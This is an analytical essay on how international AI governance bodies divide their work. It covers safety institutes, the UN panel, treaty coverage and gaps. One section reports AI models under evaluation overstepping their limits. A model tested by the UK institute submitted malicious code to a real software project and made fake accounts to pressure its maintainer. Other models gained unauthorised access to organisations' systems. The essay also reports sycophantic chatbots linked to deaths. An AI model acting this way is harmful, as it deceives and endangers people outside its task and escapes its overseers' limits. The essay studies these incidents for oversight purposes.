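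Different skills are also a better argument for separate departments than for separate organisations. The EU AI Office, for example, both runs evaluations and enforces a law. A computer scientist, Yoshua Bengio, and a journalist, Maria Ressa, co-chair the UN's scientific panel. If every body that deals with AI hires its own machine learning experts, they all compete for the same few people, a drawback of fragmentation that Cihon and colleagues had already noticed.

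A defender of the division could answer that the institutes solve this problem, because governments can concentrate their engineers there and let other bodies use the results. The think tank The Future Society makes a similar argument about the institutes themselves in *Safer together*, an article it wrote for the OECD's AI policy site before the Network's first meeting. It suggests that each institute could specialise, so that they compete less for talent, but warns that an institute that relies on a partner for a critical task will be unable to carry it out if diplomatic tensions end the cooperation.

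Some duplication is also useful. In 2024 the American and Singaporean teams discovered a fault in their test settings only because both had run the same mathematics benchmark. The scarcity of engineers is therefore a good reason to gather them in a few places, but not in just one. Other bodies still need technical advice. For example, a UNESCO official who has to assess a supplier's answers needs someone with technical knowledge to consult.

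### Confidential access

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the two institutes to decide what to pass on to the rest of the Network. They would sort information into three tiers by asking whether it is proprietary or commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable models or threaten national security.

| Tier | Examples | Default |
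|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the Network |
| "Gray area" | Early research results, forecasts of capabilities, detailed testing methods, results of tests once the model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold from the Network, perhaps share with a close ally |

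Detailed testing methods are in the middle tier because attackers could use the same elicitation techniques.

The risk of a leak grows with every additional government that holds a secret. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% with two governments, just under 10% with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 86% with 193. The 1% is invented, and real governments differ widely in how well they keep secrets.

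This argument, however, supports a different division from the existing one. Thurnherr would keep the most sensitive material from the Network's own members. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) likewise advised against sharing unreleased models across the Network. They thought companies would prefer to deal with governments one at a time, partly because the EU AI Office can regulate them and most other members can't. They suggested sharing methods of testing national security risks only among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. Kenya's representatives in the Network would then know little more about an unreleased model than UNESCO's staff do. Secrecy explains why a few national institutes do the most sensitive testing, but not why the Network's work on measurement has to be separate from the OECD's work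 on policy.

A large membership doesn't always rule out confidentiality either. The International Atomic Energy Agency has around 180 member states, and it protects what its inspectors learn by limiting which staff can see it. An AI agency could do the same. But nuclear inspectors rely on legal agreements with states, while the British institute relies on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access has been under threat. A company that feared leaks from a large agency could decline to take part. Adan and colleagues suspect that companies cooperate with the British and American governments largely because each has some power over firms on its territory.

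The premise is therefore strongest when access is voluntary. Thurnherr acknowledges that keeping companies happy would matter less if legislators gave institutes or an international agency a right to test models, but leaks would still be a danger.

In the United States, the most sensitive access may be moving away from the country's member of the Network. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, while the standards agency that houses the American centre is only consulted. The centre had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in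 May, but it was unclear whether its evaluations would be connected to the new scheme.

Secrecy is also a poor reason for keeping findings about rights from a multilateral body. Suppose an institute tests a chatbot already on the market and finds that it writes weaker job references for women. Publishing that result would not help anyone build a weapon or a better model. It could embarrass the developer, which might then cooperate less, so the institute would have a motive to keep quiet. But that is a drawback of relying on the developer's goodwill, and the institute would be hiding that drawback if it called the result sensitive.

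### Speed and legitimacy

International trade talks have become slower as more countries have joined them. Cihon and colleagues cite a 1947 round in which 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, and a round begun in 1986 in which 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later round also dealt with services and intellectual property, so the number of parties wasn't the only cause of delay.

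The evidence from the AI bodies is more mixed. The small group that formed the Network declared its ambition to cooperate in May 2024 and launched the Network six months later, with results from a first joint test. UN members, who include nearly every country, committed to a scientific panel and a dialogue in September 2024, but the first report and the first session did not come until July 2026, about 22 months later.

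The difference in speed was harder to see once both bodies were running. The Network took 15 months from its launch to publish eight points of consensus and 20 months to complete its first best-practice guidance. The UN panel's members took up their posts on 12 February 2026 and presented a report less than five months later. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the panel was summarising existing research while the Network was working out shared methods. Still, there is better evidence that a small group can start quickly than that it can agree quickly.

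The UN has an obvious advantage in legitimacy. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for a UN advisory body, reports that body's estimate that in 2024 only seven states took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred took part in none. By contrast, every UN member could vote on the experts for the UN's AI panel, and 117 voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

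Broad support in a universal body did not settle whether the panel would be trusted. Britain's representative said the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and scientific rigour, and urged the members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. Ukraine objected to an expert nominated by Russia because of the expert's reported links to a state-owned bank.

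Adan and colleagues think the division would be worthwhile if the Network gave other forums speed and technical expertise and gained legitimacy and inclusiveness from them. Ho and colleagues similarly thought that small groups of frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first, but added that a club of like-minded countries may find it harder to bring in others later.

By the time a wider group joins, testers may have built their software around the Network's rules, and changing them will be expensive. Yoruba was one of the languages in the Network's first joint test, but Nigeria, where most Yoruba speakers live, isn't a member. Nigerian officials can comment on AI testing in the UN Dialogue, but if the Network has already settled a method, they may only be able to approve of or object to a decision others have made. The Network's defenders can reply that its guidance is voluntary,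 that members have left several questions open, and that tests for hacking ability can't wait for 193 governments. The last point is persuasive for hacking, but less so for deciding what counts as a harmful answer in Yoruba, because Nigerians have knowledge of this that the members lack.

### The United States as a test case

The United States should be a good test of whether a narrow technical agenda helps cooperation survive. Its government has turned against many international organisations since January 2025 but remains in the Network.

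| Body | American position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Network | Member |
| OECD | Member |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Signed in 2024, not ratified |
| UNESCO | Leaving on 31 December 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing its experts |
| UN Dialogue | Attended the first session at working level |

The US departure from UNESCO fits the premise, though indirectly. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, State Department spokesperson Bruce (2025) objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its attention to the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member. Cottiero and Haggard (2025), in *Here We Go Again*, note that both Democratic and Republican administrations had opposed Palestine's admission. This will be the third American withdrawal, according to the Greek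 newspaper To Vima. None of the stated reasons concerns AI. UNESCO's work on AI ethics is losing an important government because UNESCO also deals with culture, heritage and the recognition of states. A body that only discusses how to score tests is less exposed to such disputes.

The UN panel is harder to reconcile with the premise. It summarises scientific evidence and has no power over anyone, but according to the UN's record, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to keep to its core missions, among which she included human rights. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. A scientific method was evidently not enough to win American support. But the panel's subject is broad, with chapters on the economy, human rights and child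 safety among others, so one could still argue that a narrow subject, rather than a scientific method, protects a body.

The Network's narrow agenda is only one of its attractions for the United States. Most of its members are American allies, its joint texts are not binding, and NIST presents it as an American creation. Any of these might explain why the government has stayed. According to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026), it withdrew in September 2026 from a European anti-corruption watchdog, which also has a fairly narrow subject. It remains in the OECD, whose agenda is broad. These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show how much the Network's technical agenda contributes to the government's decision to stay.

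Membership also requires little participation. UK AISI (2026) still listed the United States as a member when the Network met in Seoul in July, and American officials had published the consensus points in February. But the full account of the Network's test of AI agents lists participants from every member except the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke at the UN Dialogue about adoption, growth and liberty. The United States therefore takes some part in both the Network, a technical forum it helped to found, and the Dialogue, a political forum it voted against.

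The Network may have survived partly by asking less of its members. At its launch, American officials hoped it would tackle pressing safety problems and help avoid a patchwork of global governance, according to NIST. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name, and their first guidance does not cover how to interpret test results. This omission helps them avoid disputes over acceptable risk. It is a real loss, but it may be justified, because a more ambitious forum that broke up would have left nothing, while shared rules for scoring a test remain useful to whoever governs next.

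Including China, which is not in the Network, would be the hardest political test. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the two countries began their own dialogue when AI came up at the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Network shows that governments can cooperate on a technical agenda while disagreeing about regulation, but it has not shown that rivals can do so.

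### The UN panel's refusal to recommend

The UN has tried to keep evidence separate from politics in a different way. When the scientific panel presented its first report in July 2026, Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence. Ho and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for their Commission on Frontier AI, borrowing the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". They wanted to keep the experts clearly separate from the officials who pursue their countries' interests.

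The restraint allows a government that dislikes regulation to accept the report's finding that the capabilities of software agents are advancing faster than methods for controlling them, without committing itself to a law. If the report also recommended licences for developers, that government would have a reason to dispute the finding.

But it offers only partial protection. The experts still had to choose what to cover, and a report that documents links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms will put pressure on governments whether or not it tells them what to do. The American objection came before the panel had written anything. The day after the Geneva session closed, critics published an article, included in Tanner and colleagues' reading list, arguing that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

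Leaving policy advice out of the report keeps it neutral between opinions, but it also puts some readers at a disadvantage. A small country's ministry may learn from the report that reliable control methods lag behind capabilities and have nobody who can work out what to do about it. Wealthy governments have institutes and policy staff who can.

Unlike the division between institutes and multilateral bodies, the UN's arrangement formally connects the experts to the diplomats. One resolution created both the panel and the Dialogue, and the panel's report goes to the Dialogue for discussion on a fixed date each year. The work is still divided, with the science left to the experts and policy to the diplomats. When the General Assembly appointed the experts, the Dialogue's co-chairs promised to work with them so that the panel and the Dialogue would complement each other. The arrangement may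 not last, since the Assembly appointed the experts for three years and has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue.

### If all four premises hold

If the skills are different, the secrets are real, size matters as described and a narrow agenda does survive, that would justify separate organisations, but not the lack of a regular way for them to exchange work. Most of these premises support having one.

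If governments concentrate scarce engineers in a few institutes, everyone else needs to be able to ask those institutes questions. If the small group is faster and the large one has more legitimacy, they must share work to benefit from each other's advantages. Secrecy limits what they can share, but a UNESCO official could safely read everything in Thurnherr's lowest-risk tier, including evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident.

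Political survival is the only premise that counts against a channel between the institutes and the rights bodies. If officials who work on rights gained a say over the Network's agenda, the American centre, whose tasks include resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, might well leave. For a related reason, *Safer together* recommends that the Network work with the UN selectively, in ways that preserve the Network's independence and technical focus. This is a sound argument against joint decisions but only a weak one against exchanging documents. An institute could send the Council of Europe its published results, and the Council could reply with a list of things it would like measured, with neither obliged to act. The US government sent an adviser to a UN forum whose existence it opposes, so it seems willing to tolerate contact alone.

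Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants doubted that the UN would produce much at its September session. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies, like an orchestra's conductor, instead of creating new frameworks. That would require those bodies to accept the UN's lead, and the United States has told the UN to leave AI alone.

Chesterman raises a more basic doubt about arguments over institutional design. He thinks discussions of what "we" should do about AI leave out who holds power, and that companies make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. On this view, neither separating nor merging the public bodies would do much, because they would still depend on companies for access and on a few states for enforcement. A merged organisation would have no more power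 over a developer than its members were willing to give it. He accepts that some states have strong tools, such as American export controls on advanced chips, though these change with the administration.

Cihon and colleagues proposed regular monitoring of whether a fragmented system is working, perhaps by the OECD's AI policy observatory or a UN coordinating board. The monitor would check whether the bodies' rules contradict one another, whether the bodies take steps to complement one another, and whether they organise themselves to cover problems that nobody is dealing with. Outright contradictions between the institutes and the multilateral bodies are hard to find, mainly because they write about different things. Coordination is weaker. No national safety institute belongs to the multilateral bodies' shared platform, and when each side is free to ignore the other, there is no built-in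 way to identify problems that both have missed.

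## Gaps: harms and powers that fall to neither group

A gap is a harm, a power or a group of people that neither the institutes nor the multilateral bodies cover in practice. Gaps can arise in five ways, which need different remedies:

- in subject, when nobody independent examines a harm while the developer can still prevent it;
- in power, when a body knows about a harm but can't make a company cooperate or change anything;
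- in visibility, when an agency acts and people outside it can't find out what it did;
- in membership, when the people affected by a decision have no part in the body that makes it;
- in the testers' own conduct, when a test endangers outsiders and nobody has the job of protecting them.

National regulators, courts and companies belong to neither group. If one of them already does work that both groups leave undone, the gap may not matter much.

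### Discrimination before a model's release

Suppose a developer is a month from releasing a frontier model that rates equally qualified job applicants lower if they write in Jamaican English. The British institute may already have the model, but Kyle's letter of February 2025 removed bias from its focus. The American centre's tasks mainly concern national security. UNESCO, the Council of Europe and national equality bodies work on discrimination but have no access to unreleased models. The EU AI Office is better placed to act, since the EU counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. If it persuaded the developer to retrain the model for Europe, applicants elsewhere would probably benefit too.

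British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly once an organisation uses a system, so responsibility falls on the system's users rather than its designers.

In his letter, Kyle named two other places for the work on bias. One was the government's AI assurance programme, which has continued. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 2025 roadmap for making assurance a recognised profession and an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. This should help companies find competent people to check their systems. But an assurance firm sees only what its client shows it, and developers don't have to hire one to check for bias.

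The other programme was the Fairness Innovation Challenge. There seems to be no public account of its work since the letter, or of anyone in it testing an unreleased frontier model. The British government moved work on bias from a body with access to such models to two programmes that apparently lack it.

The government answers that the law already covers the harm. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the human rights committee that equality, data protection and human rights law apply to AI, and that the institute's work complements the regulators', according to a UK Parliament transcript. He is right about the law. An employer who turns down Jamaican applicants because of a biased model can be liable under the Equality Act, and a tribunal doesn't need early access to the model to decide the case.

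The applicants would first have to know that a model was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that people are often unaware of AI that affects them. It also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot a risk. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported that expert witnesses had warned the same inquiry about harms that spread at scale. If 300 suppliers build recruitment tools on the model and one in five checks for this bias, 240 tools go on sale unchecked, whereas a single test before the model's release could have revealed the bias to all 300 suppliers.

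Testing the underlying model would not be enough, and regulators and courts would still have to examine the finished tools. Developers also run their own tests, and some publish results on bias in model cards, the documents that describe a new model, but they choose which groups and dialects to include. Many people work on bias, so the gap is narrower than critics of the British change sometimes suggest. But outside the EU, hardly anyone independent of the developer can look for bias while the model can still be retrained.

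### What the British institute can't compel

The UK's institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, which was a problem from early on. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report by a committee of MPs, which found that some developers had not given the institute access for testing before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico, write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, which is a long delay for a test that has to finish before a release. Contrary to the usual picture, voluntary access doesn't depend entirely on the company, because a developer willing to share a model with the institute could still withhold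 it at its own government's request.

Two parliamentary committees took up the institute's lack of powers that autumn. The human rights committee pointed out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went into more detail in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the company and the public testers disagree about how safe a model is. The last of these may matter most. If the institute concluded that a model gave real help with a biological weapon and the developer disagreed, British law would not oblige the developer to delay the release.

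A statute would be of limited help. Most of the best models come from companies based in the United States and China, and the Commons committee acknowledged that these are beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might then delay its UK release or not release the model there at all.

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point to its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and a company that cooperates willingly may show testers more than the law would require. The government also said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers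 on AI*, reported that no such bill had appeared more than two years later. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the government announced plans in October 2026 to adjust legislation and improve incident response.

These October plans concern security threats. In September, the human rights committee had asked for a much broader AI Bill and a single regulator. Privacy International, a campaigning charity that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a reply passed without any commitments from the government. It looks as though new powers will address security threats before harms to human rights.

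### What the Council of Europe's treaty would add

The human rights committee wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The UK has signed the Convention but, like almost all other signatories, has not ratified it.

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed one, by the European Union on 15 May, and gave no date of entry into force. Some websites wrongly describe the treaty as already in force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Fifteen Council member states, all outside the EU, have signed, and any three of them could meet the second condition by ratifying.

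The treaty also does not take effect until the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified on 10 December 2026, the three months would have ended on 10 March 2027 and the treaty would have entered into force on 1 April.

Even then, Article 3 of the Convention would leave a good deal out:

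| Activity | What Article 3 requires |
|---|---|
| Use of AI by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | The state must apply the Convention |
| Other activities of private companies | The state must address the risks, but can choose between the Convention's own obligations and other suitable measures |
| Activities that protect national security | The state need not apply the Convention, but must respect international law, including human rights law |
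| National defence | Outside the Convention |
| Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Outside the Convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The row on private companies means the treaty can work very differently from one state to another. A state that applies the Convention's obligations to companies must, for example, ensure that people have a remedy when an AI system violates their rights, while a state that takes other measures could rely on guidance and existing law, provided these fit the treaty's object and purpose. The database shows no declaration on this choice from the United States or the United Kingdom, where much frontier AI work is done.

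The Convention probably would not cover the model that marks down Jamaican English until its release, because the model is still in development. It would cover an employer's use of the model, by one route or the other. The Convention therefore does little about discrimination at the stage when institutes have access, even in a state that has ratified it.

The national security exemption also gives governments a reason to class a harm as a matter of security, because it is then easier to keep outside the Convention than a harm classed as a matter of safety or rights. Council of Europe members that use the exemption must still respect rights, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds them whatever happens to the newer AI treaty. Courts already enforce those rights, which is a reasonable ground for doubting that the AI treaty matters, but they do so only after a harm has occurred.

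### The American order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the scheme under which developers can give federal agencies early access to their models, and a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing, and that the access framework gives no purpose for the 30 days other than working out whether a model is covered. The government only has to consult NIST on the framework, and does not seem to have published it.

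Suppose the Council of Europe's staff hear that a welfare ministry plans to use a new American model, and they want to know what the US government has learned about it.

| Question | What the staff could find out |
|---|---|
| Is it a covered frontier model? | Nothing from the government, because the process is classified |
| Did federal agencies have it before release? | Only what the company or a journalist discloses |
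| Did anyone test it, and for what? | Perhaps something from NIST's centre, if it had a separate testing agreement and chose to publish |
| Did the developer change it as a result? | Only what the developer says in its model card |
| Does it treat benefit claimants fairly? | Nothing from the order; somebody would have to test it after release |

They couldn't infer much from a delay either, because a federal review or an ordinary engineering problem might push a release back by a month.

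The staff might also worry about the agencies themselves. The National Security Agency, which helps lead the scheme, is an intelligence service, and early access to a model that finds software flaws could help it conduct surveillance. There is no evidence that the agency has used the scheme this way, but if it did, a body concerned with privacy would probably not learn of it.

Decisions made in Washington can quickly affect other countries. At the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers said that many governments in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance about their access to American frontier models. The US government had delayed the release of one such model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Governments that depend on these models have an interest in how American agencies judge them, as do the people whose benefits or medical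 records those governments use the models to process.

There is a serious case for the secrecy. A public list of the models that American agencies consider most capable of hacking would help attackers choose their tools. Developers might also hold back sensitive details if they expected them to be made public. Some of what the federal government keeps to itself becomes public in other ways. Companies publish model cards and safety frameworks, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for public reporting of incidents in four categories.

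California's categories concern severe events such as loss of control over a model, so a biased benefits system would not normally appear in the reports. Several participants in the July discussion complained that they could see little of developers' internal safeguards beyond the published documents. They suggested separating what everyone should see from what only institutions and evaluators should see. A rights body mainly needs to know who tested the model, which harms they looked for and which they left out. An agency could usually publish that without helping an attacker, because it doesn't include details such as how a model broke into a server.

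### Who is missing from the Network

Kenya is the only one of Africa's 54 countries that belongs to the Network. Latin America and the Caribbean have no member, and neither China nor India has joined. These absences are a gap if they leave some people's problems unexamined, which is a separate question from whether the Network has enough members to be legitimate.

Before the first UN Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help acquiring the skills, institutions and equipment to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first.

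The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of civil society organisations from richer and poorer countries, wanted the Dialogue to go beyond a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'". It thought earlier summits had neglected harms that people in the global South already suffer. Its examples included the exploitation of workers who label data for AI companies, online violence against women, and unequal access to education and digital infrastructure. It asked the Dialogue to recommend which uses of AI governments should prohibit.

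The coalition said the Dialogue should build on the work of national AI safety institutes, among other bodies, when choosing those prohibitions, and it named HUDERIA as a model for impact assessment. It also wanted risk assessments to cover foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products are built) as well as particular applications. These proposals would extend rights work into areas the institutes cover.

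Speakers at the Dialogue described a more practical shortage. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. Urvashi Aneja, who founded a research studio in Goa, called the "lack of oversight capacity" one of the least-discussed divides in AI. Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, objected that too many discussions take place in Geneva. The coalition had similarly complained about the number of parallel meetings, and asked for money, low-bandwidth connections and meeting times that work across time zones so that poorer groups could take part.

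These requests need different remedies. A health ministry without staff who can check a supplier's claims would benefit from joint tests and training, which the Network could offer to new members. But a better rule for scoring benchmarks would not help a woman who labels violent images for low pay, and Kenya, where many such workers live, is already in the Network.

Data labellers' working conditions are hard to examine through either model testing or procurement. Most labelling happens before there is a model to test, and an official in Bogotá who wants to buy a chatbot will find it hard to learn who labelled its training data. UNESCO's Recommendation is broad enough to cover these conditions, but nobody regularly investigates them. National labour inspectors could, and in many countries they have the legal power to, but a company may move the contract to another country when an inspector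 becomes strict.

Countries outside the Network can still do some testing, because its guidance is public and the British institute's evaluation software, Inspect, is open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect. China has started its own initiatives. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations around the world to pool resources for evaluating models, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, based for now in Shanghai. According to Tanner and colleagues, speakers at the July discussion saw few African countries and no Western ones among its participants, and some thought it was more about appearances than commitments.

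Software and guidance are useful only to a government that has engineers and a model to test. An outside government can test a model only after its release, through the same interface as any customer, so a failure that appears only in Hausa or Quechua will probably be found after speakers of those languages have begun using the model. The Network has partly addressed this problem by testing models in Yoruba and Swahili. However, its members chose those languages, and nobody in Latin America had a vote on whether to add Quechua.

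### Outsiders harmed or endangered by a test

In July 2026, models the British institute was testing for hacking ability took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the test, according to AISI (2026). In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

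The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a study. A university study of how programmers respond to deception would normally need approval from an ethics committee, which would ask about consent and possible harm. Because the institute was studying a model, the people the model might reach were easy to overlook.

The institute had left internet access on and had the developers' misuse filters switched off, to find out the most the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. Evaluators have good reason to make choices that draw out a model's dangerous abilities, but the same choices can remove protection for people outside the test whom the model can reach.

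Those strangers largely protected themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* credits a human reviewer who refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. The institute's own alarm came from general network monitoring on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

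Neither group had rules for this situation. The Network's guidance of the same month doesn't cover AI agents, though its members have chosen agents as their next topic and could include the safety of bystanders. HUDERIA and UNESCO's assessment are meant for organisations that plan to use a system, and testing a system doesn't count as using it here. A team could adapt either one fairly easily, since both cover who might be affected and what remedy those people would have.

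The Council of Europe's Convention comes closest to covering harm from testing, because its research exemption doesn't apply when testing could interfere with human rights. A test in which a model sends deceptive messages to a real person might well fall outside the exemption. But the treaty isn't in force, and the UK could argue that its hacking evaluations are exempt because they protect national security.

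One argument for leaving the matter to the testers is that the institute behaved fairly well once it knew. It stopped the runs within an hour, notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the model had left behind and inform the affected users. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. The scope of that review was still under discussion in August.

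Companies have responded to similar incidents in much the same way. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected and shared transcripts with METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August, so the affected organisation can't have heard about it from Anthropic until about seven months after it happened.

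That delay is the main weakness of relying on testers to report themselves. They can notify people only about what they find, and they decide how hard to look. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) listed the institute's incident alongside those reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days earlier Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, had written to him about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. In November the Commons business committee still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap in the British framework.

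Courts are an uncertain substitute. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the incidents raised questions about liability and standards of disclosure. Criminal hacking laws generally depend on what a person intended or knew, and the institute's staff did not mean the model to attack anyone. A maintainer could sue for negligence, but would usually have to prove some loss, which is difficult when the attack failed and the main harm was a few unpleasant hours. British MPs can question ministers about what a public institute does, but a maintainer who lives abroad has no MP. For now, that maintainer depends on the institute to notice what happened, admit it and put it right.

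## Overlaps: work that both groups do

Neither group had rules to protect bystanders from a safety test, but on some other subjects both groups are busy. Institutes and multilateral bodies both study how chatbots affect people, for instance, and both publish methods for testing models. People use the word "overlap" for three different situations:

- duplication, in which two bodies carry out the same task and the second adds nothing;
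- cross-check, in which two bodies examine the same question independently, so that either could catch the other's mistakes;
- rivalry, in which bodies compete for authority, members or influence.

A cross-check is worthwhile only if the second review is independent of the first. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting a flawed study. Two reviewers who work separately will both accept it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second reviewer relies on the first one's judgement, the chance that both accept it stays at 10%. The American and Singaporean institutes' joint mathematics test was a cross-check in this sense.

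Two bodies can also work on one subject without doing the same task, and then they hardly overlap at all.

### Two scientific reviews of AI

Two international teams published reviews of the science of AI within five months of each other, and Yoshua Bengio chaired or co-chaired both. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a series that governments requested at the Bletchley summit. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July.

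| | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, advised by nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Scope | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks in seven areas, excluding military uses |
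| Human rights | Left to other assessments | A main finding and a chapter |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The February report comes from the institutes' side, at least administratively, because nine staff of the British institute worked in its secretariat. Its advisers came from a much wider group. The OECD and the UN nominated experts, and the countries that Bengio and colleagues name include China but not the United States. The OECD also supplied four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

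The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the second to concentrate on risks from frontier AI, partly so that their work would complement the UN panel's. This is a rare case of one side publicly giving up subjects because a body on the other side was taking them on.

The UN panel addresses human rights. It discusses privacy mainly in relation to surveillance of whole populations, and discrimination in relation to biased systems. It gives most space to children's rights, and cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It considers human rights impact assessments one promising remedy and describes them as established tools. Elsewhere the panel acknowledges that there is little evidence on how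 well governance instruments work in practice, so its support for impact assessments rests more on their logic than on results.

Besides rights, the panel also reviewed cyber attacks, deceptive behaviour by models and loss of control, which are all central to the February report. Both teams covered jobs, using Danish data that show almost no effect on employment and American evidence of falling demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. A government that had read the February report would have learned little about jobs from the panel's.

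The two teams differed more usefully on chatbots and mental health. In February, Bengio and colleagues found "no clear evidence" that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. They described the known cases of psychosis and suicide as isolated cases reported in the media, and thought that chatbots might amplify delusions in already vulnerable people. They also cited company data suggesting that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 490,000 of 700 million, show signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show whether chatbots cause harm, because a service with 700 million users would have many in crisis even if it harmed none of them.

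The UN panel was more alarmed. It linked sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, to severe mental health incidents "including documented deaths". It described a 14-year-old boy whose mother told the US Congress that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised fantasy and encouraged him shortly before he killed himself. UN News' *‘The science is here’* repeated the warning about deaths in its summary for the public.

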